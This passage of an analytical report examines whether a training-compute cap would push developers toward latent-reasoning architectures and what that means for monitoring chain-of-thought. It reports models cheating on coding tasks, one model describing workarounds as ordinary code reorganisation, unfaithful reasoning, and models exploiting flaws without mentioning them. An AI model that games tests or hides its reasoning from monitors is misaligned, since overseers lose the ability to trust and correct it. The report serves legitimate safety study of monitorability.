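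Huginn mostly did worse than an ordinary model trained with roughly the same compute. Geiping and colleagues say that training Huginn took nearly as much compute as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. For 800 billion tokens, the 6ND rule puts that at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. When both models wrote out their reasoning, OLMo 2 scored 66% on GSM8K and Huginn 42%. OLMo 2 also scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 61% to 31%, though Huginn won on one coding test by 23% to 10%. Looping may not explain all of the difference, because OLMo 2 had more carefully chosen data and Huginn's developers had enough compute for only one full run.

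*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger case for looping. It reports that its Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, match ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. But each Ouro model runs its layers four times, so the larger one does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 4 × 2.6 = 10.4 billion parameters, and most of the saving is in memory.

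Ouro can also learn when to stop looping. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the developers first trained the network together with a gate that chooses how many loops to run. They then froze the network and trained only the gate, based on how much one more loop would help. Such a gate can save computation on easy tokens when people use the model.

### Looped and ordinary models at equal training compute

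The most useful evidence about a cap comes from *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), who trained 116 models of four designs. One was an ordinary transformer with 20 layers. The other three reached the same depth by running a smaller block of layers two, four or eight times. All four designs needed about the same compute per token, but the looped models had fewer parameters.

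To compare them, the researchers extended the scaling law that others have used to measure algorithmic progress:

L = E + A/(N₁ + r^φ·N₂)^α + B/D^β

N₁ is the number of parameters the model uses once per token, N₂ is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of times the loop runs. As before, L is prediction error and D is the amount of training data. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a block helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if φ were 0, the repeats would add nothing.

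The estimate was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Looping a block four times is therefore equivalent to having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different blocks, but uses as much compute as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute would do better with the ordinary model.

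These experiments used at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Another pair of models, trained with 20 times more compute, showed a similar gap. But φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the researchers let two parallel streams of information pass between loops, and the two-loop version matched or beat the ordinary model at some budgets.

Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of reasoning ability. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but as well or better on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, differences on maths and simple reasoning tasks were too inconsistent to show whether looping helps with reasoning. If looping mainly helps with reasoning, a company might accept a somewhat worse general model to get that benefit.

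### LOTUS

Methods that feed vectors forward, as Coconut does, also improved. CODI trains a model to reason both in words and in vectors. When the model reasons in vectors, its internal state just before the answer is trained to resemble the state it reaches after written reasoning. A later addition, SIM-CoT, uses a second network during training to check that each vector contains the right step. Both nearly match written reasoning on GPT-2 but do worse than it on larger models.

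*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) largely closed that gap for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Its method, LOTUS, places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer. The model processes all the positions in parallel six times, refining their vectors each time. During training, each position has to predict a particular token of a written solution, which trains the vectors to match human text. Because the positions run in parallel, adding more of them doesn't increase the number of sequential passes.

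The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in the tests reported by Fan and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.1% | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| CODI | 42.0% | 52.7% | 60.8% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| LOTUS | 44.1% | 57.3% | 70.0% |
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 58.4% | 71.5% |

LOTUS scored slightly higher on average than written reasoning across three other sets of maths problems, with 63.9% against 62.1% for the largest model. Its reasoning was also faster, taking 133 milliseconds per problem compared with 339 for written reasoning when the written steps were short equations, and 141 compared with 964 when they were full sentences.

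However, LOTUS does more arithmetic, even though it takes less time. It updates 150 positions six times, for a total of 900 updates. Written solutions to these problems average about 30 tokens in the equation format, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's count for a smaller Llama model, so LOTUS does roughly 30 times as much work on the reasoning. It finishes sooner because a chip can process many positions at once, and the researchers timed it on one problem at a time, when most of the chip would otherwise have been idle. A company that serves thousands of users at once keeps its chips busy, so LOTUS might save much less time there, or none.

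The method also needs a written solution for every training problem, and the results don't show that a developer could train it where none exist. The researchers chose six blocks of positions because 99% of GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer. Leading reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for a single question, and the results don't show that LOTUS would work on problems that need that much reasoning.

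### What researchers have read in the vectors

An unreadable vector is less of a problem if researchers can translate it. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal vector to see which words that vector would produce. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues used this and other standard techniques on a small model solving three-step maths problems. They found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth of the model's six vectors.

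Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions among the ten most likely tokens for each vector. They worked backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers in a known correct solution, and also accepted numbers from the question. When the models answered correctly, the search found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. As a check, they searched for the solutions to five unrelated problems and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

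The researchers then tried to recover the reasoning without knowing the solution in advance. If a vector seems to contain 30 and the question mentions 10 and 3, the model may have multiplied them. To test this, they changed the 10 to another number and checked whether the value in the vector changed as multiplication would predict. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could reconstruct a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three.

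The method worked far less often on wrong answers than on correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points. This gives a monitor some help, since a failure to find readable reasoning is a sign that the answer may be wrong. But this kind of decoding is weakest when a model does something unexpected, which is when a monitor most needs to understand it. A larger model could also be harder to read. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to a Llama model with a billion parameters reduced the share of verified solutions by up to 49 points, though for CODI the share changed by at most 8 points.

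Other researchers have had some success with larger models. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which studies models with up to 8 billion parameters, reports that a simple linear formula can turn latent vectors back into written steps with high accuracy. It also reports that adjusting the vectors in directions identified in the study improved the model's reasoning, which suggests that the model was using at least some of the decoded information. LOTUS is even easier to decode because researchers trained it to produce the correct written tokens through its normal output layer. The layer's first guess is correct at 71% of the positions.

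*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) makes readability a design goal. Its method turns random noise into a compact latent thought, which a decoder translates into an ordinary chain of thought. A monitor could follow the model's reasoning by reading the translation, provided it includes everything the model relied on. A decoder trained on ordinary maths solutions might produce a plausible solution that leaves out anything unusual.

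*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares latent-reasoning models with similar models that don't feed vectors back. Patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning also appeared in the comparison models, and even in untrained models. Finding a number in a vector therefore doesn't prove that the model used it, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe say the same about their own results. They also cite *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) as finding intermediate values only for very short chains of steps.

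Most of these successes involve models that learned latent reasoning from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that this training may be why the vectors are readable, and that models that learn to reason latently during pretraining could be harder to decode. Early evidence from Huginn fits that warning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports little sign of structured steps inside Huginn's loop on arithmetic problems. But the model also did much worse at maths when the researchers stopped it from writing its reasoning down, so there may have been little latent reasoning to find.

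Work on newer looped models has only begun. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) follows eight of them one loop at a time, using only the models' outputs. A monitor could use the same approach to see how a model's provisional answer changes before the model writes anything. Research groups have so far released looped models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters.

A forum post, *latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, argues that latent reasoning could eventually be easier to interpret than written reasoning, because a single vector may contain a whole thought. Its author expects written chains of thought to stop being reliable in very powerful models anyway. The decoding results give the first claim some support, but nearly all of them come from maths and logic problems where researchers know which numbers or names to look for. Recognising a plan to deceive someone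 would be much harder because such a plan has no fixed form.

### Whether a cap would make latent reasoning more attractive

A limit on training compute gives developers little reason to adopt today's looped models. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) explains that looping uses extra compute to improve performance with a fixed number of parameters, while a mixture of experts adds parameters to improve performance with a fixed amount of compute. A developer short of training compute would choose a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek did, which leaves the model's reasoning in words.

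Other kinds of limit could favour looping. Belrose imagined companies responding to a cap on parameters by using fewer of them more efficiently, which is almost exactly what a looped model does. Geiping and colleagues point out that looped models need less communication between chips, which makes them easier to train on hardware with slow connections. The US used the speed of these connections as one of its first criteria for restricting chip exports, and a secret project might have to spread its chips across several small sites. In both situations, looping would be more useful than it is to a company with one large data centre.

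Coconut and CODI, by contrast, reduce the number of steps a model takes to reach an answer. Replacing 25 tokens with 8 could save compute during reinforcement learning, which would matter if the cap counted that stage. This is probably the best argument that a cap on training would encourage latent reasoning. At present, however, these methods lose accuracy, and the loss grows with the size of the model. LOTUS avoids most of that loss but does more arithmetic instead of less. A developer would need a method that matched LOTUS's accuracy while using about as little compute as Coconut.

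Unrestricted companies would want such a method too. Researchers, some of them at Meta and Microsoft, developed Coconut and LOTUS to make reasoning faster or use less compute, without a cap pushing them to do so. But according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), every extra loop adds to the delay and, in standard software, multiplies the size of the KV cache. The paper's subtitle recommends looping only once.

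A cap near the current frontier wouldn't stop researchers from improving these methods either. Training Huginn took about 1/65 of 10²⁵ FLOP, and testing a new loop design as Schwethelm and colleagues did takes only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extra value a cap gives to better algorithms could therefore matter over many years, even though existing methods don't suit a cap well.

A developer might also combine reasoning in vectors with reasoning in text. In a comment on Arike (2025), *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, a review of the field, the writer nostalgebraist asks whether the two are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a model that reasons well in vectors will write less. If they are complements, the best model might loop its layers and still write at length, as Huginn does when it gets its highest maths scores. A monitor would then still have text to read, but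 more of the reasoning would happen outside that text.

How far a cap pushes developers in this direction depends largely on whether looping becomes efficient to train. At φ = 0.46 looping wastes training compute, and even at 0.65 it only sometimes breaks even. If a new design raised φ above 1, repeating a block would help more than using the same number of separate blocks, and a developer at the legal limit would have a strong reason to adopt that design.

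## Experiments with networks not built on language

Looped language models still learn from human text and answer in words. Some researchers have built networks that don't use language at all. These are the extreme case of step 3, because they write no reasoning that people could read. Two small puzzle-solving networks from 2025 did surprisingly well with very little compute, though only on narrow tasks. Researchers have also worked out part of what happens inside networks like these, so it may be possible to partly understand a system that produces no readable text.

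### Two tiny puzzle-solvers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, call written reasoning "a crutch" and propose a network that does all its reasoning in internal vectors. Their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two modules, a fast one for detailed work and a slow one for planning:

- fast state ← f(fast state, slow state, question), several times
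- slow state ← g(slow state, fast state), once

After a few of these cycles, an output layer turns the slow state into a complete answer. The network can then continue from where it left off for another round to try to improve the answer. During training, the researchers correct the answer after every round but trace each error back through only the last update of each module, which keeps memory use low.

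HRM was trained on about 1,000 examples per task, with no text and no worked solutions. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. The language models that were tested on the same problems scored zero on both sets. HRM also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

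A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design and got better results. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with two layers and, for ARC-AGI, 7 million parameters. It keeps a current answer y and a scratch vector z, and updates them using the question x:

- z ← f(x, y, z), six times
- y ← f(y, z), once

TRM repeats this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. Each round passes through 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 layers, so a full run passes through 672. An observer can decode y into a provisional answer at any point. But z, which Jolicoeur-Martineau compares to a chain of thought, doesn't correspond to a solution when decoded the same way.

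| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same puzzles | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Grok 4 was already well ahead of both small networks in 2025, and language models have improved much since then. The small networks are notable for how little compute they need. Training TRM for ARC-AGI took about three days on four H100s. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in standard 16-bit arithmetic, so the run used no more than about 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10²⁵ cap. No cap near the current frontier would restrict research on this scale, which fits Byrnes's view that the most important experiments may be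 small.

TRM takes more compute to run than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reusing the same layers reduces the number of parameters but not the number of steps. On ARC-AGI, the network also solves many altered versions of each puzzle and chooses among the answers by vote.

### What the scores depended on

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that aren't available online. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model but didn't consider the second meaningful progress.

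The two-speed design mattered little. When the testers replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the score was within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. The outer loop, in which the network revises its own answer, mattered much more. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop in training. A network trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both were limited to one round when answering.

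HRM also learns each puzzle separately. When it answers, it receives only the new grid and an identification code, not the puzzle's example grids, so it must have learned which rule goes with that code from the examples during training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 puzzles in the test, using their examples but not their answers, it scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on 560 other puzzles. So most of its ability came from training on the test puzzles, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it hasn't trained on.

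TRM has the same limitation. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a published version of the model scored 40%, but zero when given blank or random codes. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 points of the 40%. Repeated steps added much less. The model scored 38.25% after its first step and at most about 40.5% after later ones. These figures describe a single trained model, and other versions may gain more from repeated steps.

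A language model can take on a task that nobody trained it for, whereas each of these networks needs training for its particular puzzles. It is also unclear how to scale them up. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made TRM worse, probably because it had so little data to learn from. She also notes that TRM can give only one fixed answer to each question, so it can't yet do the open-ended work of a language model. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a follow-up, cites work on generative versions, which would address this limitation.

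ARC Prize's contest is a small-scale example of research under a compute limit, because entrants may use only a fixed amount of compute during the competition. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that the original Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) needed far more compute than the rules allowed. A model trained beforehand for 48 hours on four H100s, then adapted briefly during the contest, scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. TRM won the first-place paper award, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but ARC Prize credits the top scores of 2024 and 2025 to a more conventional approach, in which a trained network adapts to the test puzzles.

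Both kinds of entry produce the finished grid directly, so systems with little reasoning to read did do well under the limit. However, coloured grids are unusual because a solver does not need words to describe its answer. The contest also sets no limit on earlier training, whereas a compute cap would restrict it.

### Finding out what HRM does

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's provisional answers to see how it worked. On mazes, it seemed to explore several routes at once and discard the bad ones. On Sudoku, it seemed to try a possibility and go back when it failed. They did not determine which algorithm it was running.

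Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked the internal vectors of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). On a hard Sudoku, the network's error usually stayed about the same for many rounds and then suddenly fell to zero. When the network failed, it had often settled into a stable internal state that corresponded to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM guesses repeatedly until a guess works.

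They also found HRM could fail a Sudoku with only one empty square. The method assumes the network stops changing its answer once the answer is right, but HRM's training puzzles were all very hard, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. Adding easier puzzles to the training data fixed the problem. Combining this with two ways of giving the network more guesses raised its score on the hard Sudokus from 55% to 96.9%.

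This work shows that researchers can find and repair a serious flaw in a network that writes nothing. It also shows that decoded snapshots can mislead researchers who hope to use them in place of chains of thought, because the snapshots had suggested an orderly search. Ren and Liu could check their interpretation only because every Sudoku has a known solution, as do the maths problems used to study latent reasoning.

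### Recurrent language models

If a cap did lead developers to replace the transformer, the most likely replacements, such as Mamba and RWKV, are closer to today's models than HRM is. Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV are both recurrent networks that learn from text. They carry a fixed-size summary of the text from one token to the next, as do most of the layers in Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next.

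A recurrent network can still write a chain of thought, but a monitor might see less of the network's reasoning there and need to rely more on interpretability. Researchers developed most interpretability tools for transformers, so it matters whether the tools also work on recurrent networks.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, ran an early test. Belrose is the critic of a pause who calls neural networks white boxes. The researchers tried three tools, beginning with steering, which pushes a model toward a behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity:

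steering vector = average activity when the model shows the behaviour − average activity when it doesn't

Steering worked on both Mamba and RWKV, though often less strongly than on transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. For some behaviours, including flattery, it had almost no effect on either model. The researchers could also steer a recurrent model through its running summary. In one case, this made RWKV tell a story in French when the user had asked in English.

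The second tool, the tuned lens, extracts a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers, and it worked about as it does on transformers. For the third, the researchers trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained a simple detector on the models' internal activity, using only questions that mentioned "Alice". The detector could still identify the right answer when Bob appeared and the model's output was false. This result matters most for safety because it suggests that people could sometimes detect when a recurrent model's output is something it internally represents as untrue.

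Later results have been more mixed. *LaTIM* (2025) notes that a transformer's attention scores show directly which earlier words it is drawing on, whereas Mamba has no equivalent, and proposes a method for reconstructing one. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe state-space models as more opaque than transformers, but they located a layer in a small Mamba model where information seemed to get stuck, and amplified some of its activity. Similar changes to seven models improved performance by an average of 8.27% across six benchmarks. But in Mamba their method selected 668 of 768 candidate components, so they found a useful place to intervene without explaining in much detail what the layer does.

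Another question is whether the two designs learn the same concepts. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, split the internal activity of a small Mamba model and a small transformer into thousands of features, each of which should ideally stand for one concept. They then looked for the transformer feature that best matched each Mamba feature, using this measure of overlap:

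J = tokens where both features are active / tokens where at least one is active

The researchers report that 99.98% of Mamba's features had a strong match, but they count anything above J = 0.35 as strong. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens need to share only 52 to pass. No pair scored above 0.412. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the cut-off after seeing the scores and didn't measure how well random features would match. The result is weak evidence that both models learn similar concepts.

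In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), Garriga-Alonso and Danielle Ensign took a narrower approach. They studied how Mamba completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", and traced much of the computation to a single layer that stores the names. This is real reverse engineering, but of a very simple skill. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still don't know how recurrent models such as Mamba store and update information in general, or how best to trace causes from one update to the next.

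### A recurrent network that plans

The most complete account of how a network reasons without words comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible, and good play requires planning. In 2019 researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban using only rewards, without building in a planning procedure. The network played better when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

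In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained a network of the same design, with about 1.3 million parameters. It sometimes paced back and forth on hard levels, which gave it more time to compute. They could predict its future moves from its internal activity with simple linear formulas, and altering that activity changed the moves accordingly. This is stronger evidence than prediction alone, because it shows that the network acts on the plan they found.

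Bush and colleagues, who included Garriga-Alonso, used a similar method in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For each square of the board, they decoded the direction from which the network planned to step onto the square and the direction in which it planned to push a box off it. Together these directions formed a map of the plan, which the researchers could watch grow and change as the network computed.

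A third study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), explained part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels represent moves in particular directions, and their activity is stronger for more promising paths. Other parts of the network extend the paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. A programmer would recognise this as a form of search, which the network learned in training.

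So training by reward doesn't necessarily produce reasoning that nobody can follow. But Sokoban makes a network's reasoning easier to follow than most tasks would. The network processes the board as a grid, so its internal activity has a place for every square, and researchers know what a plan should look like. An AI agent that negotiates contracts or manages a computer network has no such grid where researchers could look for its plans. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is also more than a million times larger than the Sokoban network.

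### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without human text or games. It combined a neural network with a search through possible moves and soon played far better than any person. Researchers later found familiar human chess concepts inside the network, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king.

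Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that people didn't already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they took chess positions and compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had also considered. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

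Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same point in a worse line. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps the number of nonzero entries small. Each direction v found this way is a candidate concept.

The researchers kept a candidate concept only if it was teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero made better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It was new if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did.

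Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in a set of positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the second set than on the first, although some improved much more than others. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the concepts rather than practice.

Even so, the experiment shows that people can learn something from a system whose reasoning never passed through language. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without names or explanations. That may be enough for a chess player, who only has to recognise a good plan. Safety monitoring would require understanding what the plan is for, and the people or programs doing it would have to work that out within seconds, with less expertise than a world-class grandmaster.

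### The era of experience

Some researchers want to extend this way of learning to AI more broadly. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI is running out of useful human data and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. They propose agents that learn continuously over months or years by acting in the world. The rewards would be based on measurable results, such as a drop in a patient's resting heart rate or an increase in a material's strength. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as a first step, since it started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated around 100 million of its own.

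Silver and Sutton don't expect these agents to think in human language. They suggest more efficient forms of thought must exist, perhaps using continuous vectors, and that agents could discover them through experience. They admit this could make AI harder to interpret and give people fewer chances to step in. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour was upsetting people and adjust, and real experiments take time, which might slow improvement.

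Critics of a compute cap fear a future close to this one, but the people who want that future have reasons unrelated to a cap. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build agents of this kind. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs, which is developing "world models". These models learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, and make their predictions in an abstract internal space instead of in words or pixels.

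Neither company is trying to work with little compute. Each reportedly raised about a billion dollars in the first half of 2026. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, so a billion dollars would pay for roughly 14 if the company spent it on nothing else. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore restrain both these projects and the language-model developers.

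Whether a compute cap would push developers toward systems that learn from experience depends on what the cap counts. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play games against itself and only 64 to train the network on the results. A cap that counted only the training would miss most of the compute used in learning from experience, which would give developers a reason to move toward it. Also counting the compute used to generate the experience would remove that reason, especially as reinforcement learning has so far needed so much compute for each gain.

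### Losing the text and losing the internals

Under a cap, people could lose readable text, interpretable internals or both. HRM, TRM, AlphaZero and the Sokoban network produce no written reasoning, so a move to systems like these would remove the text completely. A move to Mamba or RWKV would keep some of it. The evidence on whether internals would be harder to interpret is much more mixed. Researchers have explained more of the Sokoban network's planning than of any comparable skill in a frontier language model, although the comparison favors the Sokoban network because it is small.

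Garriga-Alonso said in a forum discussion that he finds recurrent networks easier to interpret than language models. He called himself biased, since he promotes this kind of research and few others in AI alignment have taken it up. He also granted that a future paradigm could be worse in other ways, for example by making reinforcement learning much easier and less compute-intensive. That would remove one of the main reasons to doubt that a compute cap would favour such a paradigm.

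The person he was answering accepted that interpretability might get easier but was more worried about the model's written reasoning. Many current safety plans assume that most of a model's important reasoning appears in its chain of thought, where it is fairly easy to monitor. Those plans would fail even if the new system's internals were unusually tidy. The same person also worried that a system that keeps learning after release would gradually lose the habits it picked up from human writing.

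Interpretability research is also slow to recover the information a monitor gets by reading text. Anyone who reads English can follow a written plan as soon as the model produces it, but researchers took until 2025 to explain part of how a 2019 network pushes boxes. A developer who abandoned readable text under a compute cap would probably have to use the new system for years before anyone understood it as well as one that writes out its plans.

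That understanding could still reduce the damage. In the first case of the invented break-even example, a pause raised the overall risk by 6 percentage points. If interpretable internals cut the risk from a system without readable text from 40% to 35%, the same pause would raise the overall risk by 4.5 points, from 26% to 30.5%. The loss of text would still count against the cap, but a smaller benefit from the added time would be enough to offset it.

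## How readable frontier models' reasoning is without a cap

A compute cap can make reasoning less readable only if developers would otherwise have kept it readable, as step 4 of the redirection argument assumes. No law has yet capped training compute, so anyone can test this assumption by looking at how readable the reasoning of successive frontier models has been. The leading models still reason mostly in words that people can follow. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives a monitor substantially less information than earlier models' reasoning did.

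### Four ways to lose readable reasoning

The case for reading a model's chain of thought depends partly on how developers train the model. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer. As Korbak and colleagues explain, developers don't directly reward or punish the words before that answer, so training puts little pressure on the model to make them look good. Those words may therefore reveal a plan that the model has learned to leave out of its answers. Researchers have also used chains of thought to find bugs that spoiled a test, and cases where a model's reasoning described its task as a likely test.

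Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could end this:

- **More reinforcement learning.** Language models used to learn almost entirely from text that people had written or judged. Rewards for correct answers don't depend on human judgement, so they may not keep the reasoning legible. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages.
- **Grading the reasoning.** A developer might reward chains of thought for being short, polite or well organised. The model could then learn to write what the grader likes.
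- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too. Developers also use chains of thought to find training tasks that models can cheat on. If they fix only the flaws that models mention, later models will mostly meet flaws that they can exploit without saying so.
- **New architectures.** A model that can reason at length in internal vectors may not need to write anything down.

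None of these requires a shortage of compute, and the first is more likely when compute is plentiful. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote the paper, so people at the leading companies already doubted in 2025 that reasoning would stay readable under ordinary progress.

They also warn that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally.

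### How researchers measure monitorability

One easy test is to have another language model grade the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* supplies a prompt that any capable model can use to score legibility and coverage, so a developer could repeat the test throughout training. The paper suggests that AI monitors might understand some reasoning that people can't. But a grader can give a high score to a clear, complete argument that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

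A harder test is whether the text helps a monitor work out what the model did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues designed in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model reads the record and answers a question about it. There are three kinds of question:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether this affected the answer.
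- **Process:** the monitor must identify the steps the model took on a problem that has only a few possible solutions.
- **Outcome:** the monitor must predict something the researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The intervention tests come closest to measuring faithfulness, because they show whether the chain of thought admits the hint's influence.

The researchers combine the monitor's two kinds of success into one score:

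g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor in these tests. A monitor that reads the reasoning also does much better than one that sees only the model's actions and answers. A cap that limited training but not how long models can reason could therefore improve monitoring.

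But allowing longer responses during training may make reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, with different limits on response length. Higher limits lowered monitorability in most areas tested. The paper suggests that tight limits encourage concise and informative reasoning.

The same study found that monitorability fell as logic puzzles became larger, although one might expect harder puzzles to make a model write out more of its reasoning. The study used a small model, and frontier models may behave differently. Still, hard problems don't guarantee useful chains of thought, because a struggling model can write a lot without showing how it reached its answer.

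### What monitors could learn from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using Sol as the monitor. At most lengths of reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol, both when it saw only the chain of thought and when it also saw the actions and answers. It did better on Astra only when it saw the actions and answers without the reasoning.

Most of the loss in monitorability came from Astra's shorter reasoning. Astra wrote less than Sol at the same effort setting and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing, so the monitor had less evidence. On three tests, including one with coding tasks that could lead a model to cheat, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer chains of thought of similar length. A company could recover some of this loss by making Astra reason for longer, but it would have to pay for the extra tokens.

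Two other tests still showed a gap when the chain of thought was longer. In one, the researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. This shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to the patient, so the text was readable but unfaithful.

Astra's wording also made some cheating harder to spot. On the coding tasks, it often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more plainly described getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor that takes the description at face value will miss the cheating either way.

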